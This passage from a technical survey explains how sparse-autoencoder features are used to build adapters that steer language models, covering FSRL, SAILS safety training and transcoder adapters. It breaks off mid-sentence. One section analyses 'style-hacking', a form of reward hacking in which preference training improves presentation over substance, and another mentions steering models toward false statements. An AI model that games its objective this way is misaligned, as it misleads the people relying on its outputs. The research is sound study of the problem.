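Choosing neurons instead of SAE features would avoid the instability of SAEs, if Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable. His essay argues that apparently unrelated meanings often grow out of one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". His 2023 project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to the Hindustan Times. The blogger thezvi objects that the headline jump from 1.7% to 90% doesn't compare like with like, and Neel Nanda replied to Cammarata that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata's co-authors on the companion paper, accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone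 and Dunlap (2026) provide evidence that is more useful for steering. They chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that the neurons' output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

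## Adapters trained to edit the features

The methods in the previous section apply the same edit to every prompt, with features and strengths chosen in advance by a person or a ranking method. In Louapre's Eiffel Tower experiments, however, no single strength suited every prompt. An alternative is to train a small module that reads each activation and computes which features to change and by how much, while the model and the SAE stay frozen.

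The main example is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), the "Feature Adapter" that Ferrao and colleagues trained to make Gemma-2 models favour highly rated answers. On the 9B model, FSRL met its training objective better than full fine-tuning did, but the model could no longer write usable answers.

### Computing the edits

FSRL intervenes at layer 12. For each feature $i$, the adapter has a trainable vector $a_i$, a bias $b_i$ and a threshold $\tau_i$. It computes

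$$u_i = a_i \cdot x + b_i$$

$$v_i = \mathrm{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i| - \tau_i,\; 0)$$

where $x$ is the activation and $v_i$ is the proposed change to feature $i$. A positive $v_i$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If $u_i$ lies between $-\tau_i$ and $\tau_i$, the adapter leaves the feature alone.

The program adds these changes to the sparse code and replaces any negative result with zero. It uses error-preserving insertion, so the outcome is

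$$x' = x + \sum_i \max(v_i,\, -z_i)\, w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's original value and $w_i$ its decoder direction. The adapter can raise any feature, including an inactive one, but it can't push a feature below zero.

The ReLU SAE from the two-dimensional example gives the activation (3, 0.2) the code (2.5, 0, 0). Suppose the adapter computes $u$ = (−0.8, 0.3, 0.05) and every threshold is 0.1. The changes are then (−0.7, 0.2, 0), the new code is (1.8, 0.2, 0), and layer 13 receives (2.3, 0.4). If $u_1$ were −4, the computed change would be −3.9, but the first feature would fall by only 2.5 because it cannot go below zero.

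Being able to weaken features makes the adapter more economical. In an earlier version for the 2B model, an adapter that could only strengthen features edited 930 of them per token on average and ended with a preference loss of 2.71. With the soft threshold, it edited 360 and reached 2.60. (The learned thresholds also beat a fixed budget of edits per token, a comparison that belongs with the later discussion of top-K.)

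Ferrao's group calls the adapter lightweight, which is true compared with the language model but not with other adapters. It needs one vector per SAE feature, each as long as the activation. The SAE for the 2B model has about 65,000 features, so the adapter has about 151 million weights, seven times as many as the earlier calculation gave for a rank-16 LoRA on every matrix. The SAE for the 9B model has only about 16,000 features, and its adapter has about 59 million weights. One pass through the data on the 2B model still took only 50 minutes and 52 GB of memory, compared with 105 minutes and 93 GB for full fine-tuning.

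### The preference loss and the L1 penalty

The training data is a version of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), to which Ferrao and colleagues add an L1 penalty on the edits:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid q) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid q) - \gamma\right) + \alpha \lVert v \rVert_1$$

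Here $q$ is the prompt, $\pi(y \mid q)$ is the probability that the steered model assigns to an answer $y$, $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing by length gives the average log-probability per token, so long answers aren't automatically at a disadvantage. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one by more than the margin $\gamma$.

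With the settings in these experiments, $\beta$ = 10 and $\gamma$ = 5, a model that assigns both answers the same average log-probability per token has a loss of about 5.01. The unmodified 2B model starts at 6.99. On a single pair, that loss would mean the rejected answer's average is about 0.2 higher than the preferred answer's. The adapter finishes at 2.58, which on a single pair would mean the preferred answer's average is 0.25 higher.

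The SimPO loss can fall even if both the preferred and rejected answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood drops more. Training uses only answers already in the dataset, not ones the model generates. The adapter therefore doesn't learn by trial and error, so the term "reinforcement learning" in the method's name is loose.

The L1 penalty is proportional to the size of each edit, so training keeps an edit only if it lowers the preference loss by more than the penalty it adds. The constant $\alpha$ was 0.1 for the 2B model and 0.01 for the 9B model, and the finished adapters edited an average of 95 and 58 features per token, respectively. Ferrao's group also tried to penalise the number of edits directly, using a JumpReLU in the adapter. The thresholds trained only at learning rates about a thousand times too high for the other weights, and the results were no better.

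### The correction as a LoRA update

Ferrao and colleagues prove that an FSRL edit is equivalent to a kind of LoRA update. The derivation is short. Let $S$ be the set of features that the adapter edits on one token, and let $s_i$ be the sign of $u_i$. Ignoring the limit at zero, each of these edits is $v_i = a_i \cdot x + b_i - s_i\tau_i$. Adding up their decoder directions gives

$$x' = x + A_S\, x + c_S$$

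$$A_S = \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i^{\top}, \qquad c_S = \sum_{i \in S} (b_i - s_i\tau_i)\, w_i$$

If a later linear layer multiplies this activation by a weight matrix $W$, the result is

$$W x' = (W + W A_S)\, x + W c_S$$

The layer behaves as if someone had added $WA_S$ to its weights and $Wc_S$ to its bias. Each term $w_i a_i^{\top}$ has rank one, so the rank of $WA_S$ is at most the number of edited features. $WA_S$ also factors like a LoRA update, with the vectors $a_i$ as the rows of LoRA's matrix $A$ and the vectors $Ww_i$ as the columns of $B$. For the 9B model, an average token gets an update of rank 58 or less, in a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions. The limit at zero doesn't change the bound. A feature that reaches zero changes by $-z_i$, which is also linear in $x$ while the feature is active, so its encoder vector takes the place of $a_i$.

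The equivalence holds only while no feature crosses a threshold. When the set $S$ changes from one token to the next, so does the update, so an engineer can't merge it into the weights like an ordinary LoRA. The proof also leaves out the rescaling that Gemma's blocks apply to their input before multiplying it by $W$, so the update is off by a factor that depends on the length of $x'$. It also leaves out that, beyond the next block, the residual stream includes outputs that earlier blocks computed nonlinearly from $x'$.

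The proof shows that every FSRL update is a LoRA update, but not that FSRL can produce every LoRA update. A LoRA can train a separate update for each matrix, whereas FSRL builds the update for every later matrix from the same $A_S$. Ferrao's group cites a theorem that LoRA can turn one network into another of the same architecture if the rank is high enough, and argues that FSRL inherits this guarantee when it edits enough features, but the proof doesn't establish this. The group acknowledges that the theorem may require changes at all layers, while FSRL works at one, and that the adapter can't distinguish between two contexts that produce the same activation there. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well FSRL optimises preferences.

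### Results on Gemma-2

The table compares the instruction-tuned models with and without training. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing. TruthfulQA here is a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. In AlpacaEval, a judge model (here Gemini 2.5 Flash) compares the model's answers with reference answers, with an adjustment for length. All columns except the loss are percentages.

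| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, original | 6.99 | 53.45 | 55.77 | 30.11 | 8.48 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.40 | 61.35 | 50.28 | Not reported |
| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 56.10 | 41.95 | 0.98 |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 60.13 | 42.34 | 2.93 |
| 9B, original | 6.09 | 75.73 | 61.02 | 33.86 | 34.71 |
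| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.78 | 59.40 | 58.24 | Not reported |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 62.08 | 43.69 | 0.20 |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 62.80 | 40.49 | 5.57 |

Although FSRL intervenes at only a single layer, its preference loss was close to that of full fine-tuning on the 2B model and lower on the 9B model. The 9B comparison is less controlled, because Ferrao's group fully fine-tuned the 2B model themselves but used a public checkpoint from SimPO's developers for the 9B model.

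FSRL's scores collapsed on the two tests that require the model to write. TruthfulQA, like the preference loss, only requires the model to assign probabilities to existing text, and the adapter didn't lower the score there. Asked about actors who began on Broadway, the steered 2B model began its answer with "Here'sanextensivelistofrenownedperformers", then invented names and mixed in Korean or Japanese characters. Text like this may partly explain the GSM8K score of exactly zero, since a scoring program can't find the answer in it even if some of the arithmetic is right.

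Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the features needed for mathematics are entangled with those that lower the preference loss. But the earlier version of the 2B adapter, with 360 edits per token, kept most of the model's mathematical ability. It scored 44.05% on GSM8K at a preference loss of 2.60, almost the same as the final version's 2.58. A low preference loss therefore doesn't have to destroy the model's arithmetic. The earlier version also used a different SAE and let feature values go below zero, so we can't tell from this comparison why it did better on GSM8K.

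A more general explanation for the bad writing is that the training doesn't constrain the model's other behaviour. Many preference methods include a KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's predictions close to the original's. SimPO omits it and relies on a low learning rate instead. Lowering the learning rate didn't noticeably improve FSRL's writing, and Ferrao's group suspects that the adapter pushes some features to extreme values because nothing stops it. They didn't test FSRL with a KL penalty.

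### The MMLU baselines

The original models' MMLU scores, 30.11% and 33.86%, are suspiciously low, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.58% for the same instruction-tuned 2B model, and *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports 52.06%. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.0% in the study of low-rank adaptation described earlier.

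Ferrao and colleagues don't explain the difference, and its cause is unconfirmed. The models seem to work properly, since the 2B model's GSM8K score of 53.45% is close to the 54.62% that Cho's group found. The prompt format is a more likely cause. Cho's group raised the 2B model's MMLU score from 51.5% to 55.19% by restricting its output to the letters A to D. That gain is much smaller than the unexplained difference, but it shows that a model can lose points on MMLU without lacking the knowledge.

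The 9B model's score rose from 33.86% to 43.69% with FSRL, but this is not evidence that FSRL added or preserved knowledge. Even the fully fine-tuned model scored only 58.24%, well below the usual score for a 9B Gemma-2 model. Training may only have made the models better at answering in whatever format the test used.

### Which features lower the preference loss

An FSRL adapter acts only by changing features that already have labels, so researchers can examine which ones it uses. Ferrao and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek V3 read Neuronpedia's description of every feature and mark those related to "alignment" (such as ethics, honesty, bias and refusals) or "style" (punctuation, lists, code formatting and other aspects of presentation). An author checked 300 features per category for each model, and agreement ranged from moderate to good.

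They then switched off the adapter's edits to one category at a time and measured how much the loss rose. The share columns below give that rise as a fraction of the adapter's total improvement over the original model.

| Edits switched off | Loss, 2B | Share of improvement lost | Loss, 9B | Share of improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | – | 2.46 | – |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 1% | 2.67 | 6% |
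| Style | 5.12 | 58% | 3.21 | 21% |
| Both | 5.45 | 65% | 4.10 | 45% |

Ferrao's group divided each rise in loss by the number of features in the category. They found that a style feature mattered about 37 times as much as an alignment feature on the 2B model and nearly 6 times as much on the 9B model. (For the 9B model, the losses in the table give 5.5, and their appendix gives 4.83.) If the features that DeepSeek misclassified contributed nothing, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

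They call this pattern style-hacking, a form of reward hacking in which training lowers the loss by changing an answer's presentation instead of its substance. The evidence is strong on the 2B model but weaker on the 9B model, where switching off every style edit removed only a fifth of the improvement. With both categories off, the 9B adapter kept more than half of its improvement, which must have come from features in neither category. The two categories also interact, since switching off both had a larger effect than the two separate effects combined.

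A second measurement is how often the features are active. On the 9B model, the adapter more than tripled style features' share of active features and cut alignment features' share by 54%. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as suppression of alignment concepts. But much of the drop may be dilution, because activating more style features lowers every other share even if just as many alignment features are active. This effect alone would cut the alignment share by about 34% on the 9B model, and by 37% on the 2B model, where the observed drop was 44%.

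The feature labels are another weak point, since they describe what activates a feature, not what effect it has. The 2B adapter amplified the same features most strongly in three sample answers, about Broadway, the names of US states and music of the 1920s. The labels for these features concern legal proceedings, the start of a document and mathematical notation. Nothing in the answers looks like legal language, and the labels alone would not have predicted the missing spaces.

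Other evidence does suggest that preference data is mostly about manner. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared how often each feature is active on preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback. Among the 50 features most associated with preferred answers, a language model classed 28 as "discourse" features, such as polite openings, filler phrases and requests for clarification. It classed 34 of the 50 features most associated with rejected answers the same way, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only 5 of the preferred-answer features and 1 of the rejected-answer features were about structure or formatting, no more than in the random sample. In both studies, features for the topic of an answer play a small part, but the results differ on whether formatting or conversational tone matters most. The studies used different layers, SAEs and categories, and both relied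 on a language model's labels.

### Training without the style features

If the style features cause the bad writing, an adapter that can't use them should write better. Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters with those features masked out. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 0.98% to 2.93% on the 2B model and from 0.20% to 5.57% on the 9B model, but both rates remained far below those of the original models. The text had normal spacing again, although it was pompous. One answer began, "The genesis of American state appellations reflects a tapestry".

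Without style features, the 2B adapter could lower the preference loss only to 3.90, and its GSM8K score fell further, from 7.05% to 1.97%. The 9B adapter reached a loss of 2.62, still lower than the fully fine-tuned checkpoint's, and its GSM8K score recovered from 0.00% to 18.57%. The 9B adapter could therefore reach a low loss without style features, because it learned to use other features that worked almost as well.

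To explain the difference, Ferrao's group measured the share of the original models' total feature activity that comes from style features. It was about half in the 2B model and 16–21% in the 9B model. They conclude that style features are central to the smaller model's computation, so masking them forces the adapter into clumsier edits, while in the larger model they mainly interfere. This is plausible, but the group proposed it after seeing the results, and it is based on two models whose SAEs also differ in width and sparsity.

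### The adapter as a diagnostic tool

Ferrao and colleagues present FSRL as a way to find out what a training objective rewards, not as a competitor to full fine-tuning. The usual approach, model-diffing, compares a model's internals before and after training. This is difficult if an SAE trained on the original model no longer fits the new one. FSRL avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged and forcing all of the learning through a fixed set of labelled features. Once the SAE has been trained and labelled, others can use it to examine any number of datasets and objectives. However, FSRL can't discover a concept that the SAE lacks.

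The style results show how such a diagnosis can help us understand the preference loss. They identify a set of edits that lowers this loss while making the text much worse. Masking those edits also tests the diagnosis in a way that reading labels can't.

It is less clear that FSRL reveals what ordinary fine-tuning learns. The fully fine-tuned 9B model reached a similar loss and kept its mathematical ability, so it must have learned a quite different solution. FSRL shows one way to exploit the objective through a single layer's features, but full fine-tuning may exploit it differently or hardly at all. Ferrao and colleagues list a direct comparison with model-diffing as future work.

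### Other ways to make edits depend on the input

Part of the case for FSRL's large adapter is that a fixed edit can't match it. Ferrao and colleagues averaged the difference between preferred and rejected answers and added the resulting vector to every token. The best vector of this kind lowered the 2B model's loss from 6.99 to 5.39, while FSRL lowered it to 2.58. But they calculated the fixed vectors without training on the loss, so the gap reflects the benefit of training as well as that of adapting the edit to the input.

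*DSPA* varies its edits with the prompt without training a module at all. From a set of $N$ preference pairs, Wedgwood and colleagues build a table that links features of the prompt to features of the answer:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(q_k)\left[\rho_j(y_k^{+}) - \rho_j(y_k^{-})\right]$$

Here $g_i(q_k)$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active on an unusually large share of the tokens in prompt $q_k$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\rho_j$ is the share of an answer's tokens on which feature $j$ is active, and $y_k^{+}$ and $y_k^{-}$ are the preferred and rejected answers. A strongly negative entry means that feature $j$ is typical of worse answers on prompts where feature $i$ is unusually active. For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most frequently active prompt features, adds up their rows, and weakens the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. It weakens them only on tokens where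 they are already active, and never reduces their activations below zero.

The edits are much milder than FSRL's, and their effects are smaller. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers in short conversations out of 10, the 9B Gemma-2 model improved from 4.39 to 5.02, while its MMLU score barely changed, from 60.0% to 60.6%. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 21.12% to 20.00%, but the other two models' scores rose. Editing one fixed set of features for all prompts lowered the MT-Bench scores of all three models, which supports adapting the edits to each prompt. Automated judges produced the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, and they may be sensitive to the same conversational habits that the method changes.

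Cho's group did use reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense. Their small network reads the activation at each generated token, picks one feature, and adds its decoder direction at a fixed strength. The network gets a reward if the final answer is correct. This produces a readable log with one feature per token, but the gains on Gemma-2-2B were mostly small. GSM8K rose from 54.62% to 55.65%. On MMLU, the network improved on the score from restricting the output to A to D by only 0.36 points. The largest clear gain was on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, where accuracy rose from 60.17% to 65.86%. Always picking the most active feature gave 59.94%, so the learned choice made a difference there. (A further option, from Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, is to search for a suitable edit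 by gradient steps while the model runs.)

### Learned scaling

The smallest useful trained edit is a single multiplier for each feature:

$$x' = x + \sum_i (m_i - 1)\, z_i\, w_i$$

This adapter uses the scaling edit described earlier and trains the multipliers as in IA3, with every $m_i$ starting at 1. It has one multiplier per feature, so an SAE with 16,384 features has 16,384 trainable numbers, fewer than a quarter of the weights in a rank-16 LoRA on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. Engineers can package the multipliers as an adapter for Hugging Face's PEFT library, which provides LoRA and similar methods, and train them with standard tools on example answers or preferences.

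The multipliers stay fixed after training, but the edit still varies with the input because it is proportional to $z_i$. The same is true of the training signal. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x'$, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i} = z_i\,(w_i \cdot g)$$

for one token, which is zero wherever the feature is inactive. A multiplier for a rare feature therefore goes for long stretches without an update. Common optimisers base each step on a running average of recent gradients, so they may need a longer memory than usual to train such features well.

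The trained multipliers are better ranked by $|m_i - 1|$ times the feature's average value than by the multiplier alone, because doubling a feature that is rarely or weakly active changes little. If training on helpful answers mostly changed features with irrelevant labels, that would be a reason to distrust either the labels or the data. So far the approach exists mainly as a prototype, and it is not yet known how much of IA3's or LoRA's performance it can match.

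### Trained fixed vectors and small subspaces

*YaPO* learns a single vector of feature changes, $v$, and uses it for every input. Like FSRL, it adds the vector to the code, replaces negative values with zero and restores the reconstruction error. Bounhar and colleagues train $v$ on preferences, but their loss compares each answer's probability with its probability under the unsteered model. In half of the training steps they subtract $v$ and reverse the preference, so that the vector works in both directions. A vector trained on questions about customs in Portuguese-speaking countries raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy from 26.2% to 44.0% when the question named the country. Vectors trained for Spanish- and Arabic-speaking countries lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about half a point or less.

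*SAE-SSV* restricts the vector to a few features before training it. He, Jin and colleagues (2025), whose first author also led the work on SAIF, used it to change the sentiment, political leaning or truthfulness of a model's text. The method has four steps:

1. Encode labelled examples, such as positive and negative film reviews, and keep the 128 features whose values best separate the two groups.
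2. Train 50 linear classifiers on random samples of the examples, using only those features, and average their weights.
3. Keep the features with the largest average weights, using the smallest number that separates the groups best.
4. Train a vector $v$ that changes only these features.

With $z' = z + v$ as the steered code, and $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ as the average codes of the target and opposite groups, training minimises

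$$\lVert z' - \mu^{+} \rVert_2^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^{-} \rVert_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \beta \lVert v \rVert_1$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is a language-modelling loss, which rises when the text becomes less fluent. Its role is clearer after expanding the first two terms:

$$\lVert z' - \mu^{+} \rVert_2^2 - \lVert z' - \mu^{-} \rVert_2^2 = -2\, z' \cdot (\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}) + \text{constant}$$

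The squares of $z'$ cancel, so these terms have no minimum. Their gradient pushes $v$ along the difference between the two averages, and it is just as strong when $v$ is already large. The L1 penalty can hold $v$ back only on features whose averages hardly differ. On the other features, only the language-modelling loss can stop $v$ from growing.

A sentiment experiment with Llama-3.1-8B fits this analysis. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output had the intended sentiment, kept the original one, or was incoherent or off the task.

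| Version | Intended sentiment | Incoherent or off the task |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12.3% | 8.5% |
| Vector without training | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Training without the language-modelling loss | 28.6% | 43.3% |
| Full method | 63.2% | 13.3% |

FSRL has no comparable term for fluency, which makes the absence of one a plausible cause of its bad writing too.

The features in the sentiment vector mostly make sense. The largest weight, −6.76, is on a feature for negative opinions of film characters, and the next largest is on one for criticism of performance or quality. But the ten features with the largest weights also include ones for punctuation and legal injunctions. The first step fixed the set of 128 features, so the classifiers could change only their order. He and colleagues nevertheless cite the selection of the same 128 features, regardless of how many classifiers they trained,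 as evidence of a stable subspace.

Success rates were lower for truthfulness, where the aim was to make the model produce false statements. They ranged from 27.2% to 34.1% on three models. The vectors also transferred imperfectly to new data. On reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the sentiment vector raised the success rate from 20.2% to 37.8%, but the share of incoherent or irrelevant outputs rose from 16.7% to 28.7%. On TruthfulQA, the truthfulness vector raised the success rate from 32.4% to 48.9%, but the share of incoherent or irrelevant outputs rose from 9.8% to 41.3%.

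## Low-rank adapters and transcoder adapters

The adapters in the previous section all work by changing the values of SAE features. Sparse features can also shape an adapter less directly. SAILS, a method for training models to refuse harmful requests, takes the starting weights of a LoRA from an SAE's decoder directions. Steering-Conditioned LoRA uses feature values to decide which of several LoRA modules should process a token. Transcoder adapters don't use an SAE at all, and learn their own sparse features from the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version. (The repair in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* also combines a LoRA with an SAE, but only to compensate for the SAE's errors.)

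### Starting a LoRA from decoder directions

A LoRA adds the product $BAx$ to a matrix's output. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the adapter can push the output, and $A$ determines how far it pushes along each one. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) states that the resulting change can have an effective rank well above $r$. The change to a single matrix's direct output cannot exceed rank $r$, but the change can have a higher rank after several adapted matrices and the layers after them have acted on the input.

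$B$ normally starts at zero, and training has to find useful directions unaided. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, argue that this is why LoRA does poorly at safety training. In their view, concepts such as refusal and harm overlap with unrelated concepts in the activations, and training settles on directions that mix them. SAILS fills $B$ with directions from an SAE instead:

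1. At each chosen layer, rank the features by the absolute difference between their average values on safe and unsafe responses, and keep the top 30%.
2. Collect the decoder directions of these features and compute their principal components, which are perpendicular directions that capture as much as possible of the variation among them.
3. Multiply the first 16 components by 0.1 and use them as the columns of $B$.
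4. Train both $A$ and $B$ on safe responses with the ordinary language-modelling loss.

The LoRA modifies the matrix that produces the attention block's output, in five of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers.

The columns of $B$ are mixtures of feature directions rather than single features. Suppose SAILS selected two features with decoder directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). Their principal components, computed without subtracting the average, are about (0.95, 0.32, 0) and (−0.32, 0.95, 0). Together the components span the same plane as the two features, but neither component matches either feature. The real method mixes many more features. If the 30% refers to all 16,384 features of the SAE, SAILS selects about 4,900, more than the 3,584 dimensions of the activation. The first 16 components then capture the largest variation among thousands of directions, which isn't necessarily what best separates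 safe answers from unsafe ones.

Wang's group has evidence that the highest-ranked features matter. In the 2B model, multiplying the top 50 features at layer 15 by 2.5 lowered an automated toxicity score on harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28. The five features they list as examples have fitting labels, such as "Moral judgments and ethical considerations", but they come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, which the main experiments don't adapt.

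They also offer a proof that an SAE finds the right directions better than the raw activations do. Suppose the true safety directions span a space of $r$ dimensions. Subtracting the average unsafe activation from the average safe one gives a single vector in that space. If $P$ and $\hat{P}$ are the projections onto the true space and the estimated one, the error of this estimate is

$$\lVert \hat{P} - P \rVert_F = \sqrt{1 + r - 2} = \sqrt{r - 1}$$

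because one vector covers only one of the $r$ dimensions. An SAE can supply all $r$ directions, and its error shrinks towards zero as its decoder directions approach the true ones. The proof is correct, but an ordinary LoRA of rank 16 already has 16 columns, so the limit on a single vector doesn't apply to it. The proof also assumes that the SAE has a separate feature for each true concept. That is hard to take for granted when SAEs trained from different random seeds can share as few as 30% of their features.

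### Safety results

The training set has 11,532 conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers and the assistant stayed safe, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions to preserve general ability. The models are base models, which have had no instruction training. The language model Kimi K2 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 (a complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The safety rate is the share of answers rated 1 or 2.

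The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The safety rate comes from held-out conversations of the same kind as the training data. HEx-PHI is a separate set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GCG is an attack that appends an automatically optimised string to a harmful request. General ability is a combined score on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading.

| Method | Safety rate | HEx-PHI harmfulness (1–5) | GCG attack success | General ability |
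|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 57.6% | 3.95 | 34.0% | 0.411 |
| Safety prompt only | 94.2% | 1.26 | 20.2% | 0.390 |
| Full fine-tuning | 92.2% | 1.24 | 19.7% | 0.313 |
| LoRA | 92.4% | 1.54 | 20.3% | 0.350 |
| DoRA (a LoRA variant) | 86.0% | 1.48 | 20.3% | 0.340 |
| SAILS | 99.6% | 1.01 | 13.1% | 0.404 |
| Google's instruction-tuned model | 98.2% | 1.00 | 13.0% | 0.570 |

SAILS also had the highest safety rate on Gemma-2-2B (96.8%) and Llama-3.1-8B (99.2%), so the advantage over LoRA isn't confined to one model.

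The ability scores cast doubt on the comparison with full fine-tuning. The tests are ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ. If the score is their plain average, guessing would score about 0.35, since three of the tests offer four options and two offer two. The fully fine-tuned models scored 0.321, 0.313 and 0.339, slightly below guessing on all three base models. SAILS therefore beat a badly damaged model by 7.4 points, and better-tuned full fine-tuning might well close the gap. The original Gemma-2-9B's score is also suspiciously close to guessing. Llama-3.1-8B shows more clearly how SAILS affects general ability. It scored 0.674 before training, 0.670 after SAILS and 0.652 after ordinary LoRA. However, Wang and colleagues caution that the original models' scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

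None of these tests checks whether the model now refuses harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect safety rate, and the multiple-choice tests wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Some of the sample answers also aren't really refusals. When asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, the SAILS model began, "Who is your favorite superhero?" The harmfulness scale has no category for nonsense, so an incoherent answer can count as safe.

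On Gemma-2-2B, changing only the starting value of $B$ raised the safety rate from 87.6% to 96.8%. SAILS both starts $B$ away from zero and points it along SAE directions, so the gain could have come from either change. A LoRA that started from 16 random directions of the same length would have separated the two effects. The safety rate was 86.2% at rank 1, peaked at rank 16 and fell to 92.4% at rank 32. An SAE with 65,000 features gave a lower rate of 94.6%, which Wang's group attributes to feature splitting. Adapting all 26 layers instead of four lowered the rate to 92.4%.

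The settings that Wang and colleagues list for SAILS, a rank-16 LoRA on one matrix in five layers, give about 573,000 weights by their own formula, or 0.006% of the 9B model. They instead report that SAILS updates 0.19% of the model's weights, which would fit a LoRA on all four attention matrices in all 42 layers. In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, they give the figure as 0.2%. Either way, the adapter is small, but it is no smaller than the LoRA it beat.

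### Routing tokens between LoRA modules

SAILS uses the SAE only before training, whereas Steering-Conditioned LoRA, presented at ICML 2026, keeps running it once training begins. Like related methods, it trains several LoRA modules as specialists and uses a router to send each token to the ones that suit it. Routers usually take the model's dense activations as input. In *Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho argue that dense activations separate overlapping domains poorly. They instead train SAEs on the base model's activations, freeze them, and use the sparse features to route tokens.

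The features also set the effective rank for each token. In general form, an adapter of this kind computes

$$y = W_0 x + \sum_{k} p_k(z)\, B_k D(z) A_k x$$

where $z$ is the sparse code, $p_k(z)$ is the weight given to specialist $k$, and $D(z)$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that switches on some of the $r$ rank-one components and leaves the rest off. On a line of Python, for example, active features for computer code could give most of the weight to a programming specialist and switch on 12 of its 16 components, while a comma in ordinary prose might need only two. The SAE's decoder plays no part, because the features select an update without being added to the activation.

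Ferreira and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, across five domains. Average scores rose above those of the base models by 0.016 to 0.052 for following instructions and 0.017 to 0.023 for general knowledge. On harder reasoning tests, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a more difficult version of MMLU), the gains were marginal, and larger models sometimes scored below their base models. These improvements are modest for a system with several adapters and an SAE, and the comparison with base models doesn't show how much a single ordinary LoRA trained on the same data would have raised the scores.

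To test whether the SAE signal matters, the researchers replaced, randomised, shuffled or inverted it, which cut scores in the target domains by 33.6–65.6%. Removing the variable rank but keeping the SAE routing cut them by only 11.8%, so the routing matters more than the variable rank. But any trained router is likely to fail when its input is scrambled, whether or not that input comes from an SAE. If the percentages refer to whole scores, the drops are far larger than the method's gains over the base models, which suggests they mostly measure the harm done by sending tokens to the wrong specialist. The most direct test of the claim about dense activations would be to replace the SAE signal with a dense one and retrain the modules.

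The method also reduced forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on one domain after another. It cut average forgetting by 13.1%, and by 38.3% when broad instruction-following data came before narrower domains. Routing plausibly helps here because specialists that handle different tokens are less likely to overwrite one another.

### Transcoders

As *DifFRACT* (2026) defines it, a transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. The equations otherwise look familiar. For an MLP input $x$, a ReLU transcoder computes

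$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x) \rVert_2^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature's encoder row describes what in the input activates it, and its decoder direction describes what it then adds to the output. An SAE trained on the MLP's output sees only the result of the computation.

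*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests whether this helps on a model whose MLP output is by design a sum of K known vectors, one for each active neuron. A transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower than an SAE's, and its features' average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 52.6% higher. The test favours transcoders, because the model's MLP has the same form as a transcoder and most language models' MLPs are much less sparse. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that in ordinary models many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so a transcoder's separate dictionary may contain less that is new than it appears to.

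### Learning what fine-tuning changed

A transcoder adapter learns the difference between two MLPs. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained one to satisfy

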